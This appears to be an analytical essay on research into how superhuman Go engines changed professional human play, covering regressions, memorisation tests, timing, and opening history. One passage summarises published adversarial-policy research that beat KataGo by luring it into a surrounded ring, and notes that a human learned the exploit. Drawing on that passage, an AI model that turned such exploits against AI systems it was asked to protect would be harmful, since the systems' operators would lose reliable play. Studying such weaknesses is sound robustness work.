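$A$ is 1 for moves played after superhuman AI arrived and 0 for earlier ones. $N$ is 1 for the novel move of a game and 0 for all others. The adjustments allow for differences between players and between move numbers. The estimates are $\beta_1=0.598$, $\beta_2=-0.608$ and $\beta_3=0.515$, in percentage points of win rate. Adding them up gives the average score of each kind of move compared with familiar moves before AI:

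| | Before superhuman AI | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | 0 | +0.598 | 0.598 |
| Novel moves | −0.608 | +0.505 | 1.113 |
| Novel minus familiar | −0.608 | −0.093 | 0.515 |

Novel moves improved almost twice as much as familiar ones, but they still scored slightly lower. The remaining gap of 0.093 is unlikely to be due to chance, because its standard error, calculated from the reported standard errors, is at most 0.034.

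The regression shows only that novel moves were worse than known moves before the AI victories and closed most of the gap afterwards. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reports that novel moves contributed less to good decisions than known moves before the victories and more afterwards. A reader would wrongly take this to mean that new moves are now the better ones.

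Novel moves also can't directly account for much of the overall improvement, because each game has only one. If a game contributes 60 moves, the 59 familiar ones together gain 59 × 0.598 = 35.3 points, and the novel one gains 1.1, about 3% of the total. A new move could still help indirectly by leading to positions that players handle better, but the regression doesn't test that.

Shin and colleagues write that AI "may have" improved decisions by encouraging novelty, and leave the causal chain to future research. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Marc Lanctot, who worked on AlphaGo, cites their study as showing that people improved because of the AI's creative moves, which is a stronger claim than the study makes.

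### The tests against memorisation

Players could have improved simply by memorising engines' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement in moves that memorisation shouldn't be able to explain.

Roughly 40% of human moves matched KataGo's first choice. The quality of the other 60% still rose after 2016, so players weren't only repeating KataGo's first choices. But that 60% could still include memorised moves, because a player might have learned a different engine's choice or KataGo's second choice.

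They also found that move quality improved in moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games had diverged from every earlier sequence, so nobody could have memorised the whole board from that point on. This test does not rule out memorisation, however, because players memorise corners separately. Eight moves in each of four corners make 32 moves, and a player can begin a memorised pattern in an empty corner at move 25 even when the game as a whole is new.

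The third test scored players' replies when an opponent departed from KataGo's choices. Suppose dd and pp match KataGo's choices but the opponent's next move, dp, doesn't. A player who had memorised only the engine's best line would have no prepared answer, so the researchers scored the reply, pd. These replies also got better. However, professionals also prepare for common moves that aren't the engine's first choice, and in this example the opponent just takes another empty corner.

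To test whether the rise in novelty came from people copying engines, the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the data, dated just before superhuman AI arrived. If people had been copying, many of their new sequences should have stopped counting as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed. But 600,000 moves are only about 10,000 games of 60 moves, a small sample of what players could have seen on their own computers.

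Shin and colleagues conclude that memorisation can't be the only explanation for the improvement, and the tests support that for complete sequences. The tests don't show how much of the improvement comes from memorised corners and how much from better judgement. A more direct test would be to find corners where the surrounding stones make the fashionable pattern a mistake, and check whether professionals avoid it there.

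### Dating the improvement

Strong Go engines were released to the public more than a year after AlphaGo's victory, so the effects of the two events can be separated. In *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2021) studied 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. They used the Leela Zero engine to measure how much win rate each move lost, which averaged 3.52 percentage points.

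This gap barely changed in the 19 months after Lee's defeat, when players could see only the moves AlphaGo had played. It narrowed clearly after 25 October 2017, when Leela Zero became available. Players could use Leela Zero to examine any position and see its candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning with each, and the predicted continuation.

South Korea's military service provided a comparison group. Male players serve for 18 to 24 months, and the researchers identified those who had no access to the engines for at least six months. These players showed no clear improvement, while players with access did improve. The comparison is useful because both groups lived through the same publicity about AlphaGo. But conscripts could play at most one tournament match a month and had little time for any kind of study, so they are a poor substitute for a control group that kept studying without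 the engines. They also played so few games that a modest improvement would be hard to detect.

Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learned because they could see the AI's reasoning and not just its actions. The timing fits, but other things changed on the same day. For the first time, players could test their own ideas against a very strong engine, use it to analyze their own games, and repeat this as often as they liked. Immediate feedback might have helped even if Leela Zero had shown only a number. An expected continuation also shows only the moves the engine predicts, so the player still has to work out why they are good.

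The early 3-3 invasion is a partial exception, since professionals had adopted it and developed a theory about it months before Leela Zero came out. Moves alone were evidently enough to teach them an idea. The average quality of their moves may have stayed the same because one new opening affects few of the moves in a game, or because they were still making mistakes with it. Lin attributes errors by both players in one of Ke Jie's games to their inexperience with the shape.

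The improvement was limited to each player's first 50 moves. From move 51 to move 140, the gap was the same as before AI. This suggests that players mostly learned about openings, since a generally better way of judging positions should have helped at least somewhat later in the game too.

The way the gap is measured could also hide later progress. A mistake that loses two points of territory might lower the chance of winning by 15 percentage points in an even game, but by only 1 in a game that is nearly decided. If both players now open better and reach the middle game closer to even, their later mistakes will lower their chances of winning by more, even if they lose no more territory.

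### Who improved most

In a second article, *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision‐making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared 749,190 professional moves with an engine's choices. Players improved most at the beginning of the game, where uncertainty is highest. They made fewer and smaller mistakes and matched the engine's choices more often. Young players improved more than older ones, and less skilled players improved more than the best. According to *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* (Treacy, 2025), a university summary of the study, the researchers attribute such differences to digital literacy.

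Their study of corner patterns seems to show the opposite, with the top players changing most. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. The researchers think the best players understand the engine's suggestions more deeply and can therefore use them better.

Both results can be true. A weaker player starts further from the engine's choices, so adopting even a few of them improves that player's moves more than copying nearly all of them improves a top player's.

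It is harder to say whether the top players understood more. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, reports that Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised a popular eighth move in 1996. Although the move had a respectable record, professionals soon stopped playing it. Professionals evidently change their openings on the advice of someone they trust, and many trusted engines after 2017.

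### An engine as the judge

Every measure of quality so far uses the same general kind of engine that players study with. If these engines slightly overrate the 3-3 invasion, a player who adopts it will score higher without playing any better. Using Leela Zero instead of KataGo doesn't remove this problem, because two engines that learned in similar ways can share a mistake.

Strong Go programs share at least one weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The program lets KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo typically doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones.

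Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the strategy from games played by the program that found it. He then used it without a computer's help to beat a KataGo-based player in 14 of 15 games, and it also worked against Leela Zero. It is of little use against people, who usually notice when someone is surrounding a large group.

If KataGo had graded those games with the Decision Quality Index, its own losing moves would have scored about 100 and many of Pelrine's winning moves would have scored badly. Woolsey worried that TD-Gammon's rollouts had the same problem.

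This probably has little effect on the measured improvement, because such rings rarely appear in the first 60 moves of a professional game. KataGo is also far stronger than any professional in ordinary play, so its evaluations of openings are likely to be better than theirs on average. There is also some evidence that doesn't rely on an engine's evaluations. Treacy quotes Choi and colleagues as saying that better move quality eventually leads to wins, which supports the direction of the change but not its exact size. Researchers could check the size by having today's professionals play out opening positions from different years against each other.

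Measuring novelty doesn't require a Go engine, but a new sequence can be trivial. The index looks at the order of moves, so a familiar position reached in an unfamiliar order can count as new. Beheim prints the opening moves of two games, from 1916 and 2017, that diverge at move 4 but later contain the same five moves in one corner, in the same order. Shin and colleagues' data begin in 1950, so a sequence last played in 1935 would count as new when someone revived it.

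### Changes that began before AlphaGo

A comparison of the years before and after 2016 also reflects other changes around that time. Players had more online games and larger databases to study. During the pandemic, official matches moved online, where it is easier to consult an engine secretly.

One change in playing style had started much earlier. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly different parts of the board depend on each other in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They used KataGo to predict who would own each point, added a stone at random, and recorded which groups and contested areas gained or lost together. Repeating this gives a table of connection strengths, whose largest eigenvalue they call "tension". Two groups linked with strength $w$ have a tension of $w$, and three groups all linked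 to each other with that strength have a tension of $2w$. High tension means that many areas are unsettled at once and a move in one affects the others.

Tension was fairly stable until 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its old level. Cerioli and colleagues note that the rise coincides with early tree-search programs such as Crazy Stone. Those programs were much weaker than professionals, so it isn't obvious that anyone learned this style from them. Whatever the cause, someone who compared only the averages before and after 2016 would credit AlphaGo with part of a change that was already under way.

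Beginners' games have more tension than masters' games, so more tension doesn't necessarily mean better play. According to Cerioli and colleagues, beginners get into messy local fights, while modern professionals leave several areas unresolved across the whole board, as engines do. Human error rates still rise as unresolved fights accumulate, so professionals seem to have learned to enter more complicated positions without fully learning to handle them.

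### How alien were the openings?

AlphaGo's effect on openings looks modest in the longest record of human Go, although people often describe its play as alien. Beheim analysed the first two moves of 118,348 human games played from 1600 to 2024. Eight combinations cover 90% of the games. Their popularity shifted unusually fast in 2018, but the pace of change returned to its pre-AlphaGo level within a few years. Some rare openings returned, but no new family of openings appeared.

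The 1930s brought much greater upheaval. Go Seigen, Kitani Minoru and other young professionals tried many radically new openings, most of which disappeared after the war. Shin and colleagues start in 1950, so the flat trend they compare AlphaGo's effect with leaves out this period.

Beheim also treats the newer engines as a natural experiment, since they learned without human games. They rediscovered many human openings, which suggests that people had already explored this part of the game well. If those openings had been badly wrong, the engines should have settled on different ones. Brinkmann and colleagues likewise describe the shifts in opening moves as subtle, and as less alien in historical context.

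Beheim's measure covers only the first two moves, so it can't detect changes such as an invasion on move 6 or 7. He also accepts that engines have improved many well-known sequences. His results are therefore compatible with the large changes in corner play. Professionals kept the same general openings but changed what they played a few moves later.

Precedents may exist for some of those later moves too. Go Seigen opened on a 3-3 point in a famous 1933 game against Honinbo Shusai, although he was playing in an empty corner, not invading. The corner patterns that spread after 2017 look new partly because the study that counted them begins in 2003. Beheim's database goes back four centuries, so someone could search it for early 3-3 invasions that leave out the two exchanges.
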